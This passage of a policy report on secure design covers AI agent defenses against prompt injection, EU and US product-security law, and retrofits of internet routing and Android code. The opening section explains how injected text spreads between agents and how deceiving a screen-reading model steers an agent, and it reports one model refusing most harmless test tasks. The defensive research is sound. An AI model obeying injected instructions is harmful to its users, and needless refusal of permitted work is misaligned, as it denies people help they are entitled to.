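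Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with 35 hostile goals that an attacker might pursue by injecting text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks under its strict default policy. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted text as equally risky. They would let the agent perform harmless actions freely, ask the user about moderately risky ones, and save the full checks for irreversible ones such as bank transfers. They would limit confirmations because people who see too many soon approve them without reading them.

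They also describe gaps in CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL assumes the user's own request is honest and doesn't check what the agent finally tells the user, and information can still leak through indirect signs such as how long a job takes.

### Newer results from 2026

Many companies now divide work among several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't fully protect the group. One agent may correctly handle text as untrusted data, then include it in a message to another agent, which treats the whole message as instructions. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents with access to an untrusted source has this weakness. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks outside data from the instruction channel.

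They tested both versions on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, with 949 attempted injections for each model and setup. The table shows how often the injections succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
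| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The first column favors retrofits. GPT-5.5 resisted every injection without CaMeL, so the structural defense added no measurable protection on this test. But the test uses a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker would adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which adaptive attacks succeeded at least some of the time against every leading model tested. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on the attacker's wording.

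That protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points with CaMeL and less than one more with multi-CaMeL. Better models seem to write better plans, so the loss may continue to shrink. Cautious training can also make a model less useful. Even with no injected text, Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent form of AgentDojo, perhaps because they resembled a security test.

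Planning in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write alternatives for many possible screens. The average plan grew to about 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agent kept up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance with five attempts at each task, but only 28 percent with one. The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

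Foerster and colleagues found that the plan blocked injected instructions but not misleading information. An attacker who deceives the model that reads the screen can steer the agent into a branch the plan already contains. The researchers added cross-checks between different sources and between different models, but their test attacks defeated both. Policies based on the meaning of an action don't help much either, because a click at a certain point on the screen could mean almost anything.

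Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a document, the document has to determine what the agent does, which CaMeL prevents. The user must then trust the document or approve each step.

Other researchers are adding guarantees from outside the model. "CaMeLoT" uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to check a plan before it runs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts the agent in a compartment controlled by seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof of its correctness. The model receives a list of every available function, but the core lets it use only those the task requires. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. In the experiment, the permissions came from AgentDojo's solutions to the tasks. An ordinary user's request comes without a solution, so someone would have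 to decide in advance what the agent will need.

### Moving investment toward planning and training

In an October 2023 report for IAPS, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues observed that most proposals for AI safety and security concerned the end of development, when developers test a finished model and try to fix the problems they find. They expected this to become harder as models grew more powerful and complex. They recommended a "shift left", a software industry term for addressing security earlier in development, which is pictured as a timeline running from left to right.

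They asked AI companies, philanthropists and government research agencies to put more money into three stages:

- **Planning:** methods for specifying what a model must and must not do, and perhaps limits on its permitted uses.
- **Data collection:** better ways to remove harmful material, including research on creating or enhancing pathogens.
- **Training:** basic research on methods that produce safer and more secure models.

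They mainly argue that a flaw costs less to fix before other parts depend on it. They also cite the null pointer, a programming feature that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in the 1960s and later called his "billion dollar mistake" because attackers exploited it for decades. They argue that early funding might prevent AI from spreading similar flaws.

"Deep Ignorance" supports the proposal for data, since filtering the training data took less than 1 percent of the training compute and held up longer than any of the safeguards added after training that it was compared with. The case for planning is weaker. Ee and colleagues take their approach from aviation, where the strictest software standard requires engineers to show that the code meets every safety requirement and contains nothing the requirements do not call for. Engineers can do this by reading the code, but nobody can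 match each of a model's weights to a requirement, so the method would need substantial changes. Ee and colleagues acknowledge this and also want companies to keep monitoring models after release.

### Learned behavior and the limits of design

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that AI is software and should therefore follow secure-by-design principles, and it asked for public comments on those principles. *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called the principles a workable foundation for traditional software but said that AI had security problems they didn't cover.

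Advanced AI systems have been described as opaque and unpredictable, with abilities that their developers may not anticipate. Attackers can change a system's behavior by corrupting its training data, without touching its code. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that its risks are hard to assess. The field lacks the agreed technical terms needed to write a precise specification. The Future of Life Institute asked for independent audits and licenses before companies deploy potentially dangerous systems.

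The institute also proposed a technical approach, "provably safe" AI, based on a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Steve Omohundro. Programs would carry mathematical proofs that they meet a specification, and the hardware would not run any program without one. The institute presented this as proof of concept that AI can be secure by design. That seems too strong, because a proof guarantees only what the specification states. Engineers can state precisely that a program must never send a file outside the company, but nobody has precisely defined a harmless answer about biology.

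Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, found few examples of formal guarantees for the most advanced AI systems. Most existing work proved only that a small change to a model's input would not change its output. They thought building AI with full guarantees might take more time or money than current methods, so governments might have to require it.

Secure by design therefore applies most fully to the software around a model. Engineers can specify which tools an agent may use and what outside text may influence, and testers can check both. The approach applies less well to training data. A developer can decide what to leave out, but can learn how well the omission works only by trying to recover the missing ability, and Anderson's panel had already warned that failed attacks don't prove a system secure. Secure by design applies least to a model's general conduct, such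 as whether it answers honestly or recognizes a disguised harmful request. Developers can influence this through training, but they still have to test the result and correct it after release.

Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that the risk stays below a limit set by regulators. Their illustrative limit for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. Nuclear engineers justified similar figures by multiplying the failure rates of parts that fail for different reasons. AI developers can't yet do this with data filtering and circuit breaking because they don't know the failure rate of either defense. They also can't assume that the two fail for different reasons, because combining fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated both in "Deep Ignorance".

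## Laws that make secure design a condition of sale

Most of lawmakers' experience with requiring security at the design stage comes from ordinary connected products, such as routers, baby monitors and hospital equipment. They had to decide who checks a design and what happens to products already sold, and they would have to decide the same things for DNA synthesizers or AI chips.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US section 524B | CISA pledge |
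|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Most hardware and software with a data connection | Medical devices that can connect to the internet | Business software from companies that sign |
| Duty before sale | Meet security requirements and document how | Submit security plans and a list of software components | None |
| Who checks | Usually the manufacturer, sometimes an outside body | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Nobody; companies report their own progress |
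| Main penalty | Fines, recalls and sales bans | No permission to sell | None |
| Start | Reporting in September 2026, design rules in December 2027 | March 2023 | May 2024 |

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software sold in the EU whose foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection. It also covers components sold separately and remote services that a product depends on, such as the one that lets an owner open a smart lock from a phone. The Act exempts cars, certified aircraft equipment and medical devices, which have their own rules, and products made exclusively for national security or defense.

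Annex I of the Act lists the essential requirements. A product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. The requirement for secure defaults is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The product must also control access, protect the confidentiality of data, collect only the data it needs and keep its basic functions working after an attack. Its designers must limit the places where an attacker could get in.

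Manufacturers must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, which is probably the requirement that affects design most. Where appropriate, products must install these updates automatically unless the user opts out. As with DNA synthesizers, the update mechanism has to be built in from the start.

Other duties continue after the product is on the market. The manufacturer must keep a software bill of materials, a list of the product's software components, so that it can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. It must also test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and give outsiders a way to report them. Security updates are normally free.

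The manufacturer must assess the product's risks and use the results from planning through maintenance. If a requirement doesn't apply, the manufacturer must explain why in the technical documentation. For example, a requirement that owners be able to erase their data doesn't apply to a sensor that stores none. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk and requires only "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". One law can therefore cover both toys and firewalls, but inspectors have much less to test against than nuclear engineers had with Walske's limits.

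Manufacturers must support a product for as long as they expect people to use it, with a minimum of five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must show the date support ends at the time of purchase. A company that expects its router to last eight years must therefore budget for eight years of security work before it sells the first one.

Annex I of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act mainly protects users from outsiders. For example, it requires protection against changes to a program "not authorised by the user". This is the wrong threat model for a benchtop DNA synthesizer, because the owner may be the one who misuses it. The Act would probably require a networked synthesizer to have secure updates, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to stop the owner from disabling the screening for dangerous sequences.

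### Who checks the product

Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets legal requirements before anyone may sell it. Under the Act, the type of check depends on the product's main function.

| Class | Examples | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products, such as games and photo-editing software | By the manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, routers, smart locks, chips with security functions | By the manufacturer if it fully applies recognized standards; otherwise by an outside body |
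| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | By an outside body, or through a European certificate |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | Through a European certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

The outside organizations, called notified bodies, can either examine a product's design and a sample of it or approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system. After a successful assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration that the product complies and adds the CE mark.

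Most manufacturers will therefore judge their own products. To deter false declarations, national authorities can demand the technical documentation, buy products undercover and order recalls. The maximum fine for breaking the essential requirements is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once annual sales pass

€15 million ÷ 0.025 = €600 million.

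The Act also bars member states from adding their own cybersecurity conditions for selling a product on matters that the Act covers. They can still demand more of products they buy for their own use, especially for defense.

### Late standards and old products

The Act came into force in December 2024, but its design requirements apply only from December 11, 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt unless someone later modifies them substantially. A router sold in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without having to meet Annex I.

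Three years is a reasonable time for a redesign only if companies know what to build. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the broad requirements into specific ones. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

The standards, which the Commission requested in February 2025, are late. The cyberresilienceact.eu article *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* explains that a draft amendment of July 2026 gave the standards bodies two more months for those due in 2026 but did not change the dates in the law. In August the European standards body ETSI began the approval process for 17 of them, as Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*.

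The first standard came out on November 18, 2026, with more than 30 in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets out general principles for many kinds of products, and detailed standards for particular products will build on it. The timeline in the Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists more standards for October 30, 2027, six weeks before the design requirements apply. A company that waited for one of those standards would have almost no time to change its hardware.

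Without a suitable standard, the maker of a class I product can't rely on its own assessment and must go to a notified body. Member states are supposed to have enough of these bodies by December 11, 2026. Minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026) record a warning that competition for their services could intensify, partly because makers of default products may want outside assessments too.

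The EU has already delayed a similar law, its security rules for wireless devices, by a year because the standards were not ready. Those rules took effect in August 2025. The European Commission has so far kept to the dates for the Cyber Resilience Act. In July 2026 it published guidance with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) predicts that authorities and notified bodies will use it to interpret the rules consistently.

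### Reporting attacks

Manufacturers' reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and, unlike the design requirements, cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that one submission reaches both the agency and the national response teams concerned.

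The reporting platform was running by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). It's too early to judge whether the reports help, and the Commission's first official assessment isn't due until September 2028. Shortly before the launch, Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State said that the biggest obstacle was visibility, not paperwork, and that many companies lack accurate inventories of the software in their products (The IT Nerd, 2026, *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates*). Finite State sells help with this problem, but the point is plausible, because a company that doesn't know what is in its product can't quickly find out whether a flaw affects it.

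The platform is also an attractive target because it holds information about flaws that attackers are using and manufacturers may not have fixed. National teams can delay sharing a report in exceptional cases. Before the launch, an outside contractor, the national response teams and the EU institutions' cybersecurity service tested the platform's security for ENISA.

### Section 524B and the power to refuse

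Hospitals had particular reasons to want secure devices. In 2015 the FDA advised them to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because an attacker on the hospital network could take control of it and change the dose. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by such an attack. More recently, according to RAPS, the agency wrote that cyber incidents had made medical devices and hospital networks inoperable and disrupted patient care.

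Congress added section 524B to US food and drug law in December 2022. It applies to a "cyber device", which AHA's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) describes as a device that can connect to the internet and be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. According to the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, an application must include three things:

- a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
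- processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, including updates and patches
- a software bill of materials

Section 524B took effect on March 29, 2023. According to JD Supra, until October 1 the FDA generally did not refuse applications solely for failing to meet the section's requirements, so that it could help manufacturers adjust. Since then, it has been able to refuse to review an application that doesn't meet them. This is stronger than a fine after the sale because the manufacturer earns nothing from the device until it satisfies the agency.

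The FDA explains what it wants to see in guidance that it last updated in February 2026 (FDA, 2026). The guidance covers design, labeling, and the documents in an application. It isn't binding, and Blue Goat Cyber reported that the FDA had issued no binding rules under section 524B by mid-2026. But reviewers treat the guidance as the practical standard, so a manufacturer that ignores it risks a long delay.

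The law's main gap is older devices. Section 524B doesn't apply to a device that the FDA authorized under an earlier application unless the manufacturer changes it enough to require a new application. The law also does nothing directly to replace older models, so hospitals can keep using them, and many do. In 2022 the security company Palo Alto Networks examined data from more than 200,000 infusion pumps and found known security flaws in about 75 percent of them.

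### An infusion pump from design to sale

Suppose a company is designing a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The pump receives its dose limits from a hospital server over Wi-Fi, and the company expects hospitals to use it for ten years.

In its guidance, the FDA asks for a threat model and an analysis of how one attack could harm many patients. Engineers designing an infusion pump therefore have to consider an intruder who changes the dose limits on every pump in a hospital. They might decide that a pump should accept new limits only with a valid digital signature. Without a legal requirement, they might instead assume that the hospital will keep attackers off its network.

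The pump needs a root of trust to make its signature check reliable, so the engineers have to choose a processor that supports one before they design the circuit board. If they waited until just before applying to the FDA, they might have to redesign the board and repeat much of their testing.

Next the company chooses an operating system. One supplier offers a cheap system but promises only six years of security updates, so the pump would go without them for its last four years. The company has to give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities after the sale, so it can't easily ignore those years. It could choose another supplier, pay for longer support or design the pump so that hospitals can install a newer system later.

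Updates need design work too. A pump can't restart in the middle of an infusion, and it must still work if an installation fails. The engineers might reserve enough memory for two versions of the software, so the pump can return to the old one. They also have to list software components as they add them, since reconstructing the list at the end would be slow and error-prone.

The company then applies to the FDA. If it leaves out the bill of materials, the agency can refuse to review the application. If the documents are all there but weak, reviewers can ask for more evidence before they allow the sale.

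In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to the pump itself, because the EU's medical device law covers it and has its own security requirements. But the Act does apply to many of the parts the company buys. An operating system placed on the EU market after December 2027 will have to meet Annex I and come with a stated end date for support, which will make the six-year problem easier to spot. A processor sold for its security functions will also be at least a class I product.

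Neither law dictates the most important design choices. The engineers might be able to add a mechanical limit on the pump's flow that even an intruder with full control of the software couldn't exceed. The company could instead rely on passwords and signatures, and persuade the FDA that these were enough. The laws make the threat much harder to ignore, but how well a design addresses it depends on the engineers and the people who review their work.

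### The CISA pledge

CISA chose persuasion instead. In May 2024, 68 software companies signed its Secure by Design pledge, and by the end of the year there were more than 250 signatories. The pledge covers business software and cloud services but not physical products. Each company promised a good-faith effort to make progress on seven goals within a year:

- more use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
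- fewer default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of at least one common type
- more customers installing security patches
- a public policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws
- accurate public records of vulnerabilities
- better ways for customers to find evidence of an intrusion

Most of the pledge's goals call for measurable progress but set no common target, and companies choose what to measure. This makes it hard to compare companies or to show that the pledge changed anything. Amazon's cloud business, for example, reported that customers turned on multi-factor authentication for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024. This improved a default setting, but Amazon had announced the new requirement in October 2023, seven months before it signed the pledge.

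The program lost much of its leadership in April 2025, when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek left CISA, and the agency lost about a third of its staff that year. In January 2026 OMB also withdrew a related 2022 rule requiring federal agencies to obtain statements from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. OMB called the process burdensome and unproven, though agencies may still ask for such statements. Companies can keep the pledge's promises without CISA, but a voluntary program depends on attention from customers and officials, and it weakens when the people promoting it leave. The Cyber Resilience Act and section 524B would stay in force after a similar loss of staff, although enforcement might suffer.

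### Small firms and open-source developers

Security work has fixed costs that weigh more on small companies. A hypothetical €50,000 bill for a risk assessment and its documentation would add €50 to the cost of each device for a company that sells 1,000, but only 5 cents for one that sells a million. ENISA surveyed small and medium-sized companies in early 2026 and told the Commission's expert group that size was the most consistent factor in how well prepared they were. The companies were weakest at responding to incidents and looking after products over their whole lives, duties that continue for years after the sale.

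The Act lets small companies use a simpler form of documentation and pay lower assessment fees, and authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. They must still meet the security requirements, because an attacker can exploit a small company's camera as easily as a large company's. Members of the expert group asked for practical tools and templates instead of more general guidelines.

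Open-source developers had a different objection. They publish code that anyone may use for free, and commercial products contain a great deal of it. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python programming language, warned that the Commission's first draft could make it liable for products that other people built with its code.

Lawmakers changed the text considerably. The final Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for, or to open-source software that its developers don't make money from. Organizations that support such software for commercial use, called stewards, need a security policy and must report some attacks, but authorities can't fine them. The company that puts the code in its product has the main responsibility. It must check the component with due care, report any flaw it finds to the developers and share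 any fix it has written.

This is fairer than the first draft, but companies that need to show they took care may still send volunteers many requests for documents. The Act allows for voluntary security attestations that many companies could reuse. In June 2026 the Commission was still waiting for an outside report on how to set them up.

### Security or paperwork

All three instruments rely heavily on documents, and a company can produce good documents for an insecure product. Listing an old encryption library in a pump's software bill of materials doesn't replace the library. A company can also describe an attack in its risk assessment and then dismiss it as unlikely. The danger is greatest under the Cyber Resilience Act's default class, where the company approves its own assessment.

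However, some documents are hard to write well without changing the design. The pump company couldn't honestly promise ten years of patches unless it chose parts that someone would support for that long. Rules are probably more useful when they require something an inspector can test, such as rejecting unsigned updates, than when they require a description of good practice.

There is little direct evidence that either law has made products more secure. The Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements don't yet apply. The FDA has applied section 524B for more than three years, but it doesn't routinely publish the applications it refuses, so outsiders can't count how many failed on security or compare the designs before and after. A useful study would compare the vulnerabilities in devices authorized under section 524B with those in similar older models, adjusting for the extra time researchers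 have had to find flaws in the older ones.

AI could also make compliance harder to maintain. The Commission told its expert group in June that new AI models' ability to find and exploit software flaws had raised serious concern. A product can comply with the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities when it ships and have several a month later. The faster people find flaws, the more a product's security depends on how quickly its manufacturer fixes them, and documents written before the sale are weak evidence of how quickly it will.

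A commentator quoted in Medical Device Network's *FDA could intensify focus on medtech cybersecurity in 2026* expected the FDA to go beyond checking documents and begin auditing whether manufacturers' security processes work after the sale. False statements can also bring penalties, and Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) describes the False Claims Act as a growing risk for device makers with poor security. In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims under that law that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws. Illumina denied the allegations.

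## How much harder it is to add security later

Only thin evidence about ordinary mistakes supports software engineers' frequent claim that a mistake costs 30 or 100 times as much to fix after release as during design. A large modern study found no such rise in cost during development. Records of actual retrofits are better evidence, and they show that the difficulty varies a great deal. The effort to secure internet routing took 18 years to cover half of all routes, while China covered most of its own in a few months.

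### Where the figures come from

The 100-fold figure goes back to Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the aerospace company TRW, who first reported the effect in 1976. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* combined data on large systems from TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. On the larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about 100-fold between the first requirements and delivery. People who quote the figure usually leave out that the cost rose much less on small projects.

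*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation of the effect to Boehm's book or his related work. The original studies did not publish their data points, so nobody can recheck them. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine entries as evidence, but only Boehm's book used real data from several projects, and four of the others were invented examples.

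*Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024) credits the 30-fold figure to a different source, a 2002 NIST report by Tassey, which it describes as comparing fixes after release with fixes during design. It then says the lesson applies to security as well as to errors, and quotes Anderson's 1972 report in support. Extending the lesson to security needs its own evidence, because adding a missing protection may be much harder than correcting a wrong line of code.

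Other evidence is mixed. Experts from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixing a defect in a large project after delivery costs more than 100 times as much as fixing it early, but they did not provide their data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

### The study of 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the effect on 171 software projects that ended between 2006 and 2014. The projects included banking systems, medical devices and engineering tools, and the typical team had six or seven people. Developers logged their time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers used these records to compare requirements errors caught at once with those not caught until testing.

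| Origin of the defect | Median time to fix, early | Median time to fix, late |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 13 minutes (system test) |
| Code | 10 minutes (code review) | 13 minutes (system test) |

Only the threefold rise for planning errors was statistically significant. Fix times did not increase dramatically among the slowest tenth of fixes either. For requirements errors, the threshold for that group rose from 42 minutes to 126.

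The researchers suggest that better tools and working methods may have removed the effect. A programmer in 1976 might have waited hours to see the result of a change, whereas by the 2010s Facebook could distribute a new version of its main program in 30 minutes.

All 171 projects in the study used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers plan carefully and review their own work early. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the institute that created the method. The data also stop at delivery, so they can't be used to test the claim about fixes after release. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep rises even before delivery, so finding no such rise in their own data is informative. That is a fair argument against Boehm's curve, but it has little bearing on fixing a flaw in a million routers that people have already installed.

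They also didn't separate severe defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. They accept that the effect may survive in complex or high-assurance systems, where bad early decisions about the architecture "may be too expensive to change". Many of the security problems in the earlier cases came from such decisions. A programmer can correct a wrong calculation in one place, but a system with no check on who may read a file needs that check added everywhere a program opens one.

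Bliss and colleagues give the example of MS-DOS, the operating system Microsoft supplied for IBM's first personal computer. Its designers planned for one user on an isolated machine. Once people connected their computers to networks, strangers could reach those machines, and the design no longer suited the threat. The problem was in the design itself, not in a programming mistake that a reviewer could have caught quickly.

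### Internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A network announces its blocks of addresses to its neighbors, the neighbors pass the announcement on, and routers across the internet use the announcements they receive to choose paths.

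BGP has no way to check whether an announcement is true. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, acknowledged in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* (2006) that nothing in the protocol stops an attacker from forging, changing or deleting announcements. APNIC Labs' *A Survey on Securing Inter-Domain Routing Part 1* attributes the omission to the "mutually trusting environment of the early Internet".

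The engineers had some excuse. Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* quotes McKenzie, who worked on the internet's predecessor, the ARPANET, as saying that he and his colleagues thought they were building a prototype and that the designers of a later network would learn from their mistakes. The same article describes a parallel military project that needed secrecy from the start. Its designers began work on encryption in 1973 and had it running by 1976. Early security was therefore possible when the customer insisted on it, but the project's encryption work never reached the civilian internet.

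Routers prefer the more specific of two announcements, so a false announcement can divert traffic by covering a narrower block of addresses than the real one. If a company announces a block of 1,024 addresses and a stranger announces 256 of them, traffic for those 256 goes to the stranger. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a narrower block of YouTube's addresses. The company's provider passed the announcement on, and for about two hours YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan.

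The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) adds the missing check. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the networks allowed to announce it and the smallest part of the block they may announce. Other networks can check announcements against these records and drop any that conflict. They still accept announcements for which no record exists, so a network faces no penalty for joining late. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would reject those announcements, but the first networks to do so would have cut themselves off from most of the internet.

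Work on RPKI began in 2006, and the regional registries that hand out addresses began issuing certificates in 2011. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reports that records first covered most routes of the older and more common address type on May 1, 2024. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) reports that the share of all routed blocks with a valid record rose from 54.0 percent in September 2025 to 70.3 percent a year later. It had risen by only three or four points in each of the two previous years.

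China caused much of the jump. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, the country's coverage rose from 4 to 81 percent between April and July 2026, as its national registry published records for the main internet providers. The signed record for China Mobile's main network grew from 69 entries to 19,975. The technology had been available for 15 years, but the work took only months once a few large organizations decided to act.

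Signing the records is the easier half of the work, but they have no effect unless other networks check them. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports that only 26.6 percent of measurement points were on networks that did so in February 2026. Operators put off checking because they fear dropping legitimate traffic, and some have old customer systems that aren't compatible with it. Their fear is reasonable, since a mistake in North Korea's own records took the country's whole small network offline, according to Kentik.

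Even so, invalid routes no longer travel far. IPinfo found that a typical valid route reached 596 of the routers that feed public monitoring systems, while a typical invalid one reached two. The two results are compatible because much of the internet's traffic passes through a small number of large carriers, and a carrier that drops an invalid route also protects the networks behind it. But the monitors cover only part of the internet, so an invalid route can still do harm locally without reaching many monitors.

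RPKI also checks only who may announce a block, so an attacker can still falsely claim to be one step away from the rightful network. A newer addition called ASPA lets networks publish a list of their providers so others can spot an impossible path. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 4,136 networks had such records on November 16, 2026, about 90 more than a week earlier. At that pace, the total would take nearly eight years to reach 40,000.

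*RPKI* (2024), a research paper, found that even the older system was still immature, with unfinished specifications and software that gave inconsistent results. The paper still supported deployment, on the grounds that every working system has bugs and improves through use. How far false routes have spread since then suggests that this was right. The incomplete retrofit has prevented a good deal of harm, but routing was exposed for decades before it.

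### Security at the ends of a connection

Arguably, the internet also gained sound security late without fixing how it routes traffic. Browsers and websites began encrypting their connections in the mid-1990s, and the practice became nearly universal over the next 25 years. A hijacker who diverts traffic meant for a bank now receives data they can't read, and can't easily pose as the bank because they lack its private key.

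This worked because the encryption runs at the two ends of the connection, so the carriers in between did not have to replace their routers. It shows that security added late can work well, but it covers only some threats. Encryption would not have kept YouTube reachable in 2008. A hijacker can also store encrypted data and try to decrypt it later, or obtain a false certificate by diverting the messages that a certificate issuer uses to check who controls a website.

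The openness that left the early internet exposed also had benefits. The historian Janet Abbate told Xconomy that the telephone company AT&T tried to stop customers from attaching their own devices, whereas anyone could connect almost anything to the internet. Strict identity checks in the 1970s might have prevented some later attacks, but they might also have kept the network small. Accepting some insecurity in return for faster growth can be reasonable for an ordinary technology.

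### New code in Android

Much of Android, Google's phone operating system, is written in C and C++, languages that let a faulty program read or write memory it should not touch. An attacker can often use such a memory-safety flaw to take over a device. Languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of these flaws automatically.

Rewriting all of Android would have been very expensive, so from about 2019 its developers wrote more of their new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone except for bug fixes. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that the share had fallen below 20 percent for the first time. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to an estimated 36 for the whole of 2024, so the drop in share was not simply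 due to other flaws becoming more common.

The method works because most flaws are in new or recently changed code. Programmers find and fix flaws over time, so the fraction left after *t* years is roughly

e^(−t/λ),

where λ is a flaw's average lifetime. With the 2.5 years that Google used in a simulation, five-year-old code has e^(−5/2.5) ≈ 0.135 times as many flaws per line as new code, or about 7.4 times fewer. Lifetimes from an independent study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. Once developers stop adding new flaws of this kind, the total falls even though the old code remains.

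Vander Stoep also found that developers worked faster in Rust, the safer language. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. He estimates that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line. That estimate rests on one near-miss in about 5 million lines of fairly new code, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is too large to be an accident. A hardened memory manager, an older kind of retrofit, would have made the flaw in that near-miss impossible to exploit.

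Android's results come from Google, which chose the policy, but they are the best measured evidence that an old system can become much safer without a complete rebuild. They depend on favorable conditions, since Google controls what enters the main code and the old and new languages can work side by side. Flaws become rarer only because people look for them, and some survive for years until someone with better tools looks again.

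### What AI changes

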